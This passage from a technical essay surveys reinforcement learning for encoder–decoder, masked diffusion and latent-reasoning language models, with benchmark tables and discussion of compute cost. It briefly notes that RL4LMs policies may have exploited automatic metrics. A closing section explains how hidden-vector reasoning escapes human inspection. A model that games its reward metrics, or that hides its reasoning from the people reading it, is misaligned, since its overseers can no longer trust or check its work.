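The combination helped GPT-Neo more than CodeT5 when compared with no further training (0.32 points against 0.20), but helped CodeT5 more when compared with more fine-tuning (0.70 against 0.34). I would not conclude much from either comparison, because the 0.20-point gain is ten problems, or about one standard error, and the models differ in size and pretraining.

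The finished CodeRL system also outperformed DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 1-billion-parameter model from the same year. With five submissions allowed per problem, CodeRL solved 12.6% of the test set by choosing from 1,000 samples, while AlphaCode solved 11.4% by choosing from 50,000. Part of CodeRL's lead came from a procedure that repaired and rewrote programs after testing them, so reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of it.

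In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) released RL4LMs, a library that applies the same PPO code to decoder-only models and encoder–decoders. They tested it on seven writing tasks, using T5 (220 million parameters) for six of them, including news summaries and English-to-German translation. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning improved the automatic scores on five of the six. Human raters judged the outputs for four of these tasks and found an improvement in only two, so the policy may have exploited some of the metrics.

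The same researchers tried a small version of RLHF in which both the policy and the reward model were encoder–decoders. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 as the reward model on human preferences between sentences, then used its scores to train the 220-million-parameter T5 as the policy. People preferred this policy's sentences in 682 comparisons, and those from a policy trained on an automatic metric in 587. RLHF therefore worked with encoder–decoders in both roles, though the win was modest, at about 54%.

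### AlphaProof

A much larger example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step of a proof. Lean users build proofs from tactics, short commands that change the proof state, which lists the known facts and the goals still to prove. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof's network as an encoder–decoder with 3 billion parameters. The paper's supplement specifies 18 encoder blocks and 24 decoder blocks.

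The encoder processes the current proof state. From its output, the decoder samples six possible tactics, and a value head estimates how many steps remain. A tree search then tries tactics in Lean and uses the value estimates to decide which branches to explore further.

AlphaProof's main phase of reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. In this phase, it tried to prove or disprove statements from a collection of about 80 million. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after training for another two to three days per problem on variants of that problem. An encoder–decoder can evidently benefit from reinforcement learning on a very large scale.

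But AlphaProof discards failed attempts, stores the tactics from successful proofs and disproofs, and trains the decoder to predict them. It uses the same objective as supervised fine-tuning, rather than the form of policy gradient used in PPO and GRPO. This resembles REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, except that the tree search helped choose the tactics, so they don't follow the policy's own distribution. AlphaProof is therefore not evidence of how an encoder–decoder trains with negative advantages or importance ratios at this scale.

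Its outputs are also very short. The human-written proofs used for fine-tuning contained about 300,000 tactics and 5 million tokens, or around 17 tokens per tactic. The decoder's limit during fine-tuning was 64 tokens. In pretraining, the limits were 1,024 tokens for the encoder and 256 for the decoder.

After each tactic, the encoder processes the new proof state from scratch. This takes little compute because Lean condenses everything the model needs to continue into that state, so the network doesn't have to process the earlier tactics. A chain of thought has no such summary; its state is the whole text so far, which grows with every token.

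### Gemma 2 with an added encoder

AlphaProof has no decoder-only counterpart to compare it with. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) came closer to a matched comparison by converting Google's decoder-only Gemma 2 models into encoder–decoders. The encoder is a copy of a pretrained model with the causal mask removed. The decoder is a second copy with added cross-attention layers, which started from the weights of its existing attention layers. A model called 2B-2B has an encoder and a decoder of 2 billion parameters each.

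The researchers continued pretraining on up to 2 trillion tokens, giving the first half of each text to the encoder and training the decoder to predict the second half. They then used Gemma 2's recipe for supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, changing only the learning rate. The table shows average scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and translation. Parameter counts exclude the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors.

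| Model | Parameters (billions) | After fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0 | Not reported | 39.0 |
| 2B-2B | 4.0 | 46.4 | 46.1 |
| 9B-2B | 10.4 | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.3 | Not reported | 59.6 |
| 9B-9B | 16.7 | 62.9 | 64.5 |

After RLHF, 2B-2B beat Gemma 2 2B by 7.1 points, and 9B-9B beat Gemma 2 9B by 4.9. RLHF contributed little to these leads. It changed the three encoder–decoders' scores by −0.3, +1.3 and +1.6 points, and 2B-2B was already 7.4 points ahead of the finished Gemma 2 2B before RLHF began. Small changes are unsurprising because RLHF rewards answers that people like, while most of these tests check correctness. The results don't show which layout gained more from reinforcement learning, because Gemma 2's scores before RLHF are missing. They do show that an ordinary RLHF recipe works on an encoder–decoder with nearly 17 billion parameters.

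The comparison also favours the encoder–decoders in some ways. The 2B-2B model has twice as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B, although each token passes through only about half of them, so the two need similar amounts of computation. There was no 4-billion-parameter decoder-only model to compare it with. But more parameters don't guarantee a higher score, since 9B-2B has more than Gemma 2 9B and scored nine points lower.

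The encoder–decoders also had more pretraining. To test whether this explained their lead, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on another 6 trillion tokens. Its average on a separate set of tests for pretrained models rose from 47.9 to 48.6, while 2B-2B reached 49.7. Extra training can account for a little over a third of the gap on those tests. The researchers didn't report how this control performed after fine-tuning and RLHF, where the gap between the layouts was much larger.

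To separate the effect of the mask from that of the second stack, another control used a causal mask in 2B-2B's encoder. The model then scored 41.7 after fine-tuning instead of 46.4. Most of its lead over Gemma 2 2B therefore depended on letting prompt tokens attend to later ones, which a prefix model can do with a single stack. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* likewise found that a decoder-only model improved significantly when its input tokens could attend to each other in both directions during fine-tuning.

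### The starting point for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also depends on how often the starting model succeeds. The same comparison by Zhang and colleagues is relevant to this, although it involved no reinforcement learning. They pretrained encoder–decoders, called RedLLM, and decoder-only models from scratch, with 150 million to 8 billion parameters.

Before fine-tuning, RedLLM did badly on tasks without worked examples in the prompt. Examples helped, but it still lagged far behind the decoder-only models, even when the two predicted text about equally well, as with an 8-billion-parameter RedLLM and a decoder-only model half its size. After fine-tuning on FLAN, a collection of over 1,800 tasks, the two kinds of model performed about equally well.

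A developer who copied R1-Zero and started reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained RedLLM would probably find few correct answers to reward. Fine-tuning first, as most developers do, should remove much of this disadvantage. The poor start may come from how RedLLM was trained and prompted rather than from its encoder–decoder design. RedLLM learned to predict only the second half of each training text, so it had half as many target tokens as the decoder-only models. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their prompts hid some of its abilities.

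Google DeepMind has since built encoder–decoders from its Gemma 3 models, with up to 4 billion parameters in each half. *T5Gemma 2* (2025) reports strong results after only light supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. No published experiment seems to use reinforcement learning to train long chains of thought in a modern encoder–decoder.

### Short prompts and long outputs

Suppose a 2B-2B model receives a 300-token mathematics problem and writes a 20,000-token solution. The encoder processes only about 1.5% of the tokens. The decoder writes the rest, so the encoder's parameters, half of the model's total, take no direct part in producing the chain of thought. If the model instead summarized a 20,000-token document in 300 tokens, the encoder would process about 98.5% of the tokens.

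2B-2B uses about 2 billion parameters to generate each token, as a 2-billion-parameter decoder-only model would. A 4-billion-parameter decoder-only model would take up about as much memory as 2B-2B but do twice as much computation at each step of the reasoning, because it would apply all its parameters to every token.

The encoder also adds very little sequential depth. Each half of 2B-2B has 26 layers. The encoder runs once, before the first output token, while the decoder can add another 26 layers of depth with every token it writes. Over 20,000 tokens, the decoder can add 520,000 layers of depth, compared with 26 from the encoder.

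The smaller decoder does make sampling faster. At two bytes per parameter, the GPU loads about 4 gigabytes of weights for each decoding step of 2B-2B and 8 gigabytes for the 4-billion-parameter model. Since loading weights limits generation speed, 2B-2B could generate text up to twice as fast, which matters when rollouts take most of the training time. Training still requires memory for the gradients of all 4 billion parameters. 2B-2B therefore compares well with a decoder-only model that generates text equally fast, but less well with one that uses the same amount of memory.

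The Gemma 2 study hints at whether the encoder or the decoder matters more when a model has to write out its reasoning. The table shows scores after RLHF as first the encoder and then the decoder grows from 2 to 9 billion parameters. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, WMT23 tests translation, and MATH-500 contains harder math problems than GSM8K.

| Test | 2B-2B | 9B-2B | 9B-9B | Gain from larger encoder | Gain from larger decoder |
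|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT23 | 59.9 | 65.3 | 71.1 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| MMLU | 61.5 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| GSM8K | 70.7 | 73.8 | 88.6 | 3.1 | 14.8 |
| MATH-500 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 47.2 | 1.8 | 17.2 |

The larger encoder helped almost as much as the larger decoder on translation, but it accounted for less than a tenth of the total gain on MATH-500. We would expect this if reasoning happens mainly in the decoder. The comparison may understate the encoder's value, because the cross-attention layers in 9B-2B started from random weights and the model was still improving as pretraining continued. The mathematics solutions are probably far shorter than 20,000 tokens, so the decoder might matter even more in long reasoning.

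### Conversations and tool calls

In a conversation, new text keeps arriving after the model has begun to write. If each of ten turns adds 1,000 tokens, including the user's message and the model's response, a decoder-only model processes 10,000 tokens in total, because it can reuse its stored results from one turn to the next.

An ordinary encoder can't reuse its results in this way. Every new token can change the vectors at all earlier positions, so the model has to encode the whole history again at each turn. It processes 1,000 tokens in the first turn, 2,000 in the second and 10,000 in the tenth:

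$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 55{,}000$$

That is 5.5 times as many tokens as the cached model processes. With fifty turns, the ratio would be 25.5.

This problem arises because the encoder has no causal mask. A prefix model that treats the whole history as its prompt therefore has the same problem, even though it has a single stack. An encoder with a causal mask would avoid it, but the mask lowered 2B-2B's score by almost five points in the Gemma 2 study. Developers could also encode only the first message and pass everything after it to the decoder. This would keep the total at 10,000 tokens, but the later messages would lose bidirectional attention.

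Re-encoding also increases the compute needed to score a finished trajectory. A decoder-only model can compute the log-probabilities for all ten turns in one pass over 10,000 tokens, with a loss mask to exclude the user's messages and any tool results. If an encoder–decoder re-encodes the history for each turn during sampling, the tokens in each turn depend on a different encoding. Their exact log-probabilities can still be computed, but this requires ten encodings and 55,000 tokens of processing. Training also has to compute gradients through all ten encodings and repeat the work for each further update on the same batch. It is practical for AlphaProof to treat each proof state and its tactic as a separate training example because both are short.

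Decoder-only models lose part of this advantage if the software deletes earlier reasoning between turns to save space. Suppose each turn consists of a 200-token message, 600 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer. Deleting the reasoning makes the stored results for the answer out of date, because the model computed them while attending to the deleted text. The model then has to process the answer's 200 tokens again before the next turn. Over ten turns this happens nine times, which raises the total processed from 10,000 to 11,800 tokens.

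The deletion helps the encoder–decoder more, since each earlier turn now adds only 400 tokens to the history. Its total falls from 55,000 to 28,000, about 2.4 times the decoder-only model's total instead of 5.5 times.

In training, the difference between the two layouts can disappear, because the simplest way to get correct log-probabilities is to score each turn separately with the history it actually had, which takes 28,000 tokens for either layout. One ordinary pass over the full record would give wrong log-probabilities, because later turns could attend to reasoning that was no longer there when the model wrote them. A decoder-only model can still score every turn correctly in one pass over 11,800 tokens, but the software has to include a second copy of each earlier answer and use a special attention mask to hide the deleted reasoning from that copy and from all later turns.

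## Diffusion models and hidden-state reasoning under reinforcement learning

An encoder–decoder still writes one token at a time and gives each token a probability, so the policy gradient applies unchanged. Masked diffusion language models fill in tokens in no fixed order, which makes the probability of a finished text very hard to compute. Models that reason in hidden vectors don't sample words while they reason, so there seems to be no choice whose probability training could raise or lower. Researchers have found workarounds for both problems.

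### One text, many orders

Suppose a masked diffusion model fills two masked positions with "ist gut". If it fills in "ist" first (probability 0.8) and then "gut" (probability 0.5), the probability of the text in this order is 0.4. If it starts with "gut" (0.4) and then adds "ist" (0.75), the probability is 0.3. When the sampler picks each order half the time, the text's overall probability is the average of the two, 0.35, and its log-probability is −1.050.

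In a consistent probability distribution, the two products would be equal, because the chain rule holds in any order. But the network learns each prediction separately, and nothing forces its predictions to be consistent.

For a text y of any length, the probability is a sum over paths:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{z \to y} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$$

Here a path z records which tokens the model filled in at each step, and the sum covers every path that ends in y. Ten tokens can be filled in one at a time in 3.6 million orders. Many orders pass through the same half-finished texts, which saves some computation. However, *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (Zhan, 2026) points out that there are still about 2ⁿ half-finished texts for n tokens, or around 10⁷⁷ for 256 tokens.

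The evidence lower bound avoids the sum by averaging logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of an average. In the example it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log 0.4 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 0.3 = -1.060$$

which is slightly below the true −1.050. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the two are equal only if every order gives the same probability. The bound is also cheap to estimate. The software hides random tokens of the finished answer, asks the model to restore them, and averages the suitably weighted log-probabilities over a few such maskings. Diffusion models use the same calculation in pretraining.

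The problem is worse with actual samplers, which usually keep the most confident predictions at each step, so the orders aren't equally likely. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GDSD*, explain that the bound then describes a different sampling process from the one that produced the answer. They treat this as another case of the mismatch between sampler and trainer, with the same risk of collapse.

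### When a lower bound misleads

If an answer has a positive advantage, raising its lower bound is reasonable, since this raises the minimum possible value of the true log-probability. If the advantage is negative, lowering the bound does not guarantee that the true log-probability falls. Suppose an update meant to discourage "ist gut" changes the probabilities of the two orders from 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.15. The lower bound falls from −1.060 to −1.204, as intended, but the probability of the text rises from 0.35 to 0.375, so the model produces the bad answer more often.

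This can happen because a logarithm falls steeply near zero. Making one order much less likely lowers the bound a lot, even if the other order's probability rises by more than the first one's falls. In GRPO, every answer that scores below its group's average has a negative advantage, so the problem affects a large part of the training signal.

### One-step estimates and paired bounds

The earliest of the well-known methods, d1 (Zhao et al., 2025), masks the whole answer, along with some of the prompt's tokens at random, and has the model predict all the answer's tokens at once instead of using a bound. In the example this gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, because the prediction of "gut" can no longer use "ist". The error is small for two tokens, but in a long solution the model has to predict the last line of a calculation without access to any of the others. The estimate takes only one forward pass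 per answer, as in an autoregressive model.

*SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad et al., 2025) handles negative advantages with two bounds. Training raises a lower bound on the probability of good answers and reduces an upper bound on the probability of bad ones. One upper bound comes from squaring the path probabilities, averaging the squares and taking the square root. In the example this gives 0.354, just above the true 0.35. The harmful update would raise this bound to 0.437, so training to reduce the bound would oppose that update.

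SPG's upper bound belongs to the same family but works token by token, and it includes a constant that doesn't depend on the weights. This constant doesn't affect the gradients, but it can be very large, which leaves plenty of room for the true probability to rise while the bound falls. Estimating the bound from a few random maskings also introduces a bias, and the estimates can be unstable. SPG therefore blends the upper bound with the lower one for bad answers. The blend provides a better correction for bad answers than the lower bound alone, but it may lie on either side of the true value and offers no strict guarantee.

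SPG also masks text to resemble the partly finished answers that the model works from during generation. LLaDA usually fills in one block of text at a time, so SPG masks random tokens in one block, leaves the earlier blocks mostly intact and masks the later ones completely. With answers of 256 tokens, SPG improved on the best earlier reinforcement learning methods by 3.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 2.6 on MATH-500, 18.4 on Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target) and 27.0 on Sudoku.

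### Treating each filling-in step as an action

Another approach doesn't need the probability of the text at all. The reward depends only on the finished answer, so the average reward over texts is the same as the average reward over paths. The software can therefore treat the partly masked text as the state and the tokens filled in at each step as the action, and apply the policy gradient to the path that the model actually took:

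$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ R(x, y) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, x) \Big]$$

If the model filled in "ist" and then "gut", the update needs only the two probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. The update can leave out the other order because that order gets its own updates whenever the model samples it. Among samples of "ist gut", the first order appears 4/7 of the time and the second 3/7, which are the weights the two orders have in the gradient of the text's log-probability. The lower bound's error comes from weighting them equally.

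The difficulty is the number of forward passes. LLaDA has no causal mask, so filling in a token changes the vectors at all positions, and every step needs its own pass. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 256 for a typical reasoning answer.

Zhan's method, AGRPO, scores a random selection of the filling-in steps, which on average gives the same gradient as scoring them all. Zhan tested this on GSM8K with eight H100 GPUs and 384-token answers written in 128 steps. Sampling took between 43 and 47 seconds per training step, while scoring time grew with the number of filling-in steps scored.

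| Steps scored per answer | Whole training step (seconds, rounded) | Scoring and gradients alone (seconds, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 1 |
| 8 | 54 | 7 |
| 32 | 72 | 28 |
| 128 | 158 | 112 |

Scoring all 128 steps sped up learning per update only slightly compared with scoring 32, so it wasn't worth the extra time. Even full scoring took only about two and a half times as long as sampling. This ratio should stay roughly constant for longer answers, because sampling from a full-attention diffusion model also takes one pass per step. In a separate test on smaller GPUs, a training step took about a fifth longer with AGRPO, using eight scored steps, than with d1 or SPG.

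A small selection of steps can work well partly because most steps contribute little to learning. He and colleagues found that LLaDA and a similar model, Dream, fill in over 80% of tokens with a probability of at least 0.9. Tokens predicted with such high confidence barely affect the gradient. The uncertain tokens are often connecting words in mathematics and instruction verbs in code. AGRPO picks uncertain steps more often and reduces their weight to match, which keeps the average gradient correct. In *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026) instead take the most uncertain steps, which introduces some bias but uses the passes where the gradient is likely to be largest.

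Kunde and colleagues also use the diffusion model's predictions of all the missing tokens at every step. With these predictions, the software can complete the answer at once and have the checker score it. This reward serves as an estimate of the value before the step. When the final answer is right, the step gets an advantage of 1 if the quick completion was wrong and 0 if it was already right. An autoregressive model would have to write a whole continuation to get a similar estimate.

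### Merging steps and changing the attention mask

Wang, Turok and colleagues (2026), in *d2*, reduce the number of passes in two ways. The first, StepMerge, divides the path into segments and uses one pass per segment, as if the model had filled in all of a segment's tokens at once. The result is exact if every step has its own segment, and it is the same as d1's estimate if there is only one segment. On Sudoku, 16 segments gave about the same accuracy as 32 or 64 with much less computation, but training often failed to work well with very few segments.

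The second method, AnyOrder, computes exact probabilities for the whole path in one pass, but it needs a different attention mask. Each token can attend only to tokens the model filled in earlier, wherever they are in the text, and masked positions cannot attend to each other. The mask is therefore causal in generation order rather than text order. The input contains the finished tokens plus a masked copy of each position, which doubles its length, and the network makes its predictions at the masked copies.

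This method only works with a model trained for this kind of attention. LLaDA was trained with every position attending to every other, so it can't use the method as it stands. When Wang, Turok and colleagues applied the new mask to answers generated by LLaDA, they got an average log-probability per token of −3.05 instead of the true −0.13. This is equivalent to a typical token probability of 0.05 instead of 0.88.

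For models that had such training, exact probabilities helped. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, converted to write in any order, scored 62% on GSM8K before reinforcement learning, 63% after training with d1's estimate and 67% after training with exact probabilities for the same compute. AnyOrder also beat StepMerge with eight segments at training a model with 190 million parameters to write toxic text, which the original model rarely did. Both models are small, but comparing AnyOrder with StepMerge is informative because they differ mainly in how accurately they estimate the same quantity.

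Both methods still leave out part of the path. At each step the model predicts tokens for all masked positions, and the sampler chooses which predictions to keep. Raajesh and colleagues include this choice in the action. Their sampler draws positions with probabilities that depend on confidence, instead of always keeping the most confident predictions. If the model predicts "ist" with a probability of 0.8 and "gut" with 0.4, the sampler could keep "ist" first with a probability of 0.8/1.2, or two thirds. Training can then also reward a good order. Raajesh and colleagues construct a small example in which changing the order raises the reward but the gradient for the tokens alone is zero, so the usual update would never lead to this improvement.

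AGRPO avoids this problem during training by choosing positions at random, which makes the choice independent of the weights. When testing the model, Zhan instead keeps the most confident predictions. The gains don't depend on this change, since the trained model still scored 83.8% on GSM8K when positions were also random in the test, against 66.6% for the original LLaDA.

### Gains on LLaDA

Most of these experiments start from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the accuracies that Raajesh and colleagues report for 256-token answers. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems.

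| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA before reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 32.4 | 35.5 | 41.2 |
| d1 (one-step estimate) | 80.6 | 36.0 | 39.0 | 45.5 |
| SPG (upper and lower bounds) | 83.9 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 50.6 |
| StepMerge (merged steps) | 83.3 | 39.1 | 39.9 | 50.1 |
| Mask-aware (merged steps and positions) | 85.9 | 42.2 | 43.1 | 52.8 |

The later methods clearly beat d1. StepMerge follows the model's actual path, while SPG relies on bounds, but StepMerge does no better here, so following the path may matter less than avoiding d1's very crude estimate. The mask-aware method also approximates the path. It uses 32 segments, scores 12 of them, and gets the probabilities for the positions from the same forward passes. Some of its lead is small in absolute terms, since 2.5 points on HumanEval are about four problems.

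AGRPO reached 88.0% on GSM8K and 39.4% on MATH-500 at the same length, while scoring 24 steps per answer. I would be careful about ranking it against the methods in the table, because Zhan used a cleaned version of the GSM8K test, measured higher starting scores for LLaDA (79.9% and 36.6%) and reported the best of several late checkpoints. Results can also vary for the same method. SPG's published GSM8K score is 86.1%, but Raajesh and colleagues got 83.9% when they ran its public code.

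Results on Sudoku are harder still to compare. With 256-token answers, the original LLaDA scores 6.7% in the d1 paper, 27.7% in the SPG paper and 25.5% in Zhan's test, so the prompts and test conditions evidently matter a lot. In Zhan's comparison, AGRPO reached 95.2%, far above all three baselines. However, the puzzles are only four-by-four grids, and the reward gives partial credit for every correct cell, which is much easier to learn from than a single pass-or-fail reward.

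Zhan also compares AGRPO with GRPO on an autoregressive model, DeepSeekMath, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Model and training | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Mathematics test before | Mathematics test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath with GRPO | 82.9 | 88.2 | 46.8 | 51.7 |
| LLaDA with AGRPO, 512 tokens | 78.2 | 88.1 | 37.4 | 42.0 |

LLaDA caught up with DeepSeekMath on GSM8K. On the harder test, which was MATH-500 for LLaDA and MATH for DeepSeekMath, the two models improved by about the same amount, and LLaDA stayed almost ten points behind. LLaDA's larger gain on GSM8K doesn't mean that AGRPO is the better algorithm, because LLaDA had more room to improve there. Its MATH-500 result comes from training on GSM8K problems. Training on the harder MATH problems helped less, and Zhan suspects this is because the original model too rarely found a correct solution to learn from.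 Autoregressive models face the same limit when every answer in a group is wrong.

Reinforcement learning also made LLaDA better at writing several tokens at once. When Zhan allowed only 32 steps for 384 tokens, or 12 tokens per step, the trained model still scored 59.7% on GSM8K, about eight times the original model's score. For developers who care mostly about the cost of running a model, generating text in fewer steps could offset some of the extra cost of training it.

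By 2026, the missing log-probability no longer prevented reinforcement learning on diffusion models. The exact gradient for a sampled path is available, and an approximation needs perhaps one or two dozen forward passes, compared with one for an autoregressive model. The remaining problems are this extra computation and uncertainty about scale. These tests used answers of at most 512 tokens and models of at most 8 billion parameters, often with only a small fraction of the weights trained. They don't show how well a random selection of steps would work for a chain of thought with 20,000 tokens.

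Tang and colleagues avoid the log-probability of an answer altogether. They build a teacher from the previous version of the model by shifting its predictions according to each answer's advantage, then train the new version to match it. The formula for the shift comes from the same known solution as DPO. The method doesn't use a ratio of answer probabilities, so errors in that ratio can't destabilise training. It beat the best earlier methods based on lower bounds by up to 19.6 percentage points on planning tasks with Dream-7B. With LLaDA, the gains were between 0.6 and 5 points.

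### Back to left-to-right blocks

LLaDA can fill in tokens in any order, but in practice developers restrict the order. After supervised fine-tuning, it predicts the end-of-text marker with high confidence, so a sampler that keeps the most confident predictions fills the later positions with these markers first and leaves room for only a short, stilted answer. AGRPO therefore has the model finish one block of 12 tokens before starting the next. The model generates a 384-token answer as 32 blocks from left to right and can choose the order only within each block.

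Block diffusion models build this order into the network. The chain rule then applies to whole blocks:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \log \pi_\theta\big(y^{b} \mid x,\ y^{<b}\big)$$

where y with the superscript b is the block at position b. Only the terms inside the sum need a bound. If each block held a single token, the bound would be exact and the model would be autoregressive. With blocks of two tokens, a ten-token text has five blocks with two orders each, so ten short paths are enough to compute its exact probability. Larger blocks bring back the need for an approximation, but not across the whole text.

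*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to train models of 16 and 100 billion parameters at Ant Group. A block-causal mask lets each block attend to itself and to earlier blocks. During training, the network receives a partly masked copy of the answer next to the finished text, and one pass gives predictions for all the blocks at one level of masking. The software repeats this for several levels, so it doesn't need a pass for every filling-in step. It combines the results into a lower bound, which it uses in a clipped ratio similar to PPO's. Because the ratio still uses lower bounds, the problem with negative advantages remains in principle, but only within single blocks.

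The mask also lets sampling use less compute, because the software can reuse stored results for finished blocks, as it does for single tokens in a decoder-only model.

The larger LLaDA2.1 model averaged 73.5 across a broad set of benchmarks in its more careful mode, generating 3.6 tokens per forward pass. In a faster mode, it averaged 72.3 and generated 5.9 tokens per pass. Its predecessor, LLaDA2.0, averaged 72.4, and two autoregressive models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Ling-flash-2.0, averaged 73.1 and 71.5. The improvement over LLaDA2.0 can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because LLaDA2.1 also learned to correct tokens it had already generated. But the results show that reinforcement learning can be part of training a competitive diffusion model with 100 billion parameters.

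The diffusion model that has gone furthest with this kind of training has also lost much of its freedom to generate tokens in any order. It writes blocks from left to right, applies a causal mask between them and reuses stored results, just as decoder-only models do with tokens. It can still write several tokens at once and revise them.

### Reasoning without sampled words

Diffusion models still sample words, while hidden-state reasoning removes them from the intermediate steps. In 2024 Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, which feeds the last layer's hidden vector back into the network as the next input, in place of a sampled word. This keeps the extra serial computation that written tokens provide, and a vector can carry much more information than a single token.

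Coconut learned to reason using hidden states through supervised training. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) notes that early methods of this type often shortened the reasoning but reduced accuracy.

The vectors cause a problem for reinforcement learning because the network always computes the same ones from a given prompt and set of weights. If the software sampled 16 answers to a prompt for GRPO, all 16 would share the same hidden reasoning and differ only in the words of the final answer. The update could still change the reasoning, because the gradient can flow back from the log-probabilities of the answer's words through the vectors. But the group would contain no alternative lines of reasoning to compare, and the vectors would have no action probability of their own for the update to raise or lower.

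The simplest remedy is to add noise. Suppose the network computes a value of 1.0 for one number in a vector, and the software adds random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 and gets 1.3. The probability density of this value now depends on the network's output, and the derivative of its logarithm is

$$\frac{1.3 - 1.0}{0.5^2} = 1.2$$

The update moves the network's output from 1.0 towards 1.3 if the answer is good, and the other way if it is bad. This is the ordinary policy gradient with a continuous action instead of a choice from a vocabulary. The noise has to be large enough to produce different reasoning but small enough that the later layers can still use the vector.

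### Latent-GRPO

*Latent-GRPO* uses a different kind of vector, a mixture of word embeddings. If the model's most likely next words are "gut" at 0.6 and "schön" at 0.4, it feeds in 60% of the embedding for "gut" plus 40% of the embedding for "schön", instead of choosing one word. After a series of such steps, the model writes its final answer in ordinary tokens.

To make the mixtures vary, the software adds random noise to the logarithm of each word's probability and converts the results back into weights. If "gut" gets noise of 0.2 and "schön" gets 1.0, the weights become about 0.40 and 0.60. An earlier method, Soft-GRPO, uses the probability density of this noise as the log-probability of the step, which allows PPO-style ratios and clipping. But Soft-GRPO did not reliably outperform ordinary training on text, and stronger noise made the model collapse.

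One of the three problems *Latent-GRPO* identifies is that noise can push the hidden reasoning vectors away from anything the model has learned to use, and the reasoning may then never end. Answers that reach the length limit get an advantage of zero and don't count towards the group's mean or standard deviation. Reinforcement learning can't create hidden reasoning from nothing, so training starts with a model that has learned it through supervised fine-tuning.

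The second concerns the direction of the update. When an answer succeeds, the push on a word's log-probability is proportional to

$$1 - e^{-\Delta}$$

where Δ is the noise the word received. With noise of 1.0 the push is +0.63, but with noise of −0.5 it is −0.65. Part of a successful mixture therefore becomes less probable. *Latent-GRPO* treats this as a mistake and shifts the noise so that it is always positive. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the mixture unchanged, so only the update is affected.

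The original update was not obviously mistaken. If noise reduced the share of "gut" and the answer succeeded, a policy gradient should, on average, reduce that share in future. The new rule also reverses some gradients during later updates, so its log-probability is no longer that of any real distribution. *Latent-GRPO* acknowledges this and calls it a surrogate. The case for the change depends on whether it improves training, much as it does for the approximations used with diffusion models.

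The third problem is specific to mixtures. Suppose one successful answer begins by factorising an equation and another begins with the quadratic formula. A text model can learn to give both openings a high probability, and sampling will then pick one. A model that must produce a single vector may learn the average of the two, which may lead to neither method. The risk is greatest at the first step, because all the answers share the same prompt. *Latent-GRPO* therefore updates the first step using only the correct answer with the highest average surrogate log-probability. Later steps have different histories, so it can use all the answers for those.

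The experiments used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with 7 billion. On four harder benchmarks, including AIME, *Latent-GRPO* scored 14.8 percentage points higher on average than the model it started from and 4.3 points higher than GRPO on written reasoning. Its reasoning took 3.3 times fewer steps. On four easier benchmarks, it scored 7.9 points higher than its starting model and needed 4.4 times fewer steps than text-based GRPO. Long rollouts use most of the compute in training, so a reduction of this size is attractive. The result still needs to be confirmed on larger models, where text-based training has been refined far more.

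Reinforcement learning also works on models that reason in hidden vectors, but only after some modification. When a text model samples from its vocabulary, it gets variety, a probability for each action and a commitment to one line of reasoning in a single step. Latent reasoning needs a separate method to supply each of these, and each method so far introduces its own approximation.

### What a reader loses

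A reader can follow a calculation in a written chain of thought, find the line with the wrong sign and change it to see whether the answer changes, though the text may be incomplete or misleading. A reader cannot do this with a Coconut vector, because its numbers have no agreed translation into words, and any translation would come from a second tool that might be wrong.

The mixtures in *Latent-GRPO* are somewhat easier to inspect, since the software can list the words in each one and their weights. But "40% gut, 60% schön" doesn't show whether the mixture reflects uncertainty between two words or carries information in its exact proportions. A list of likely words at each step also doesn't show which words from different steps belong to the same line of reasoning.

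The amount of unreadable computation also grows. If a 60-layer model takes 300 hidden steps before writing its first word, up to 18,000 layers of computation, instead of 60, can build on each other without producing readable text.

Masked diffusion models lose much less, because their intermediate states are made of words and gaps. But the finished text doesn't show the order in which the model wrote it, and the final answer may have come before the reasoning that appears to support it. Models that revise their own tokens, such as LLaDA2.1, can also overwrite an early draft. Developers can preserve both the writing order and the overwritten drafts by storing the text after every step.

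## Did post-training entrench decoder-only models after 2022?

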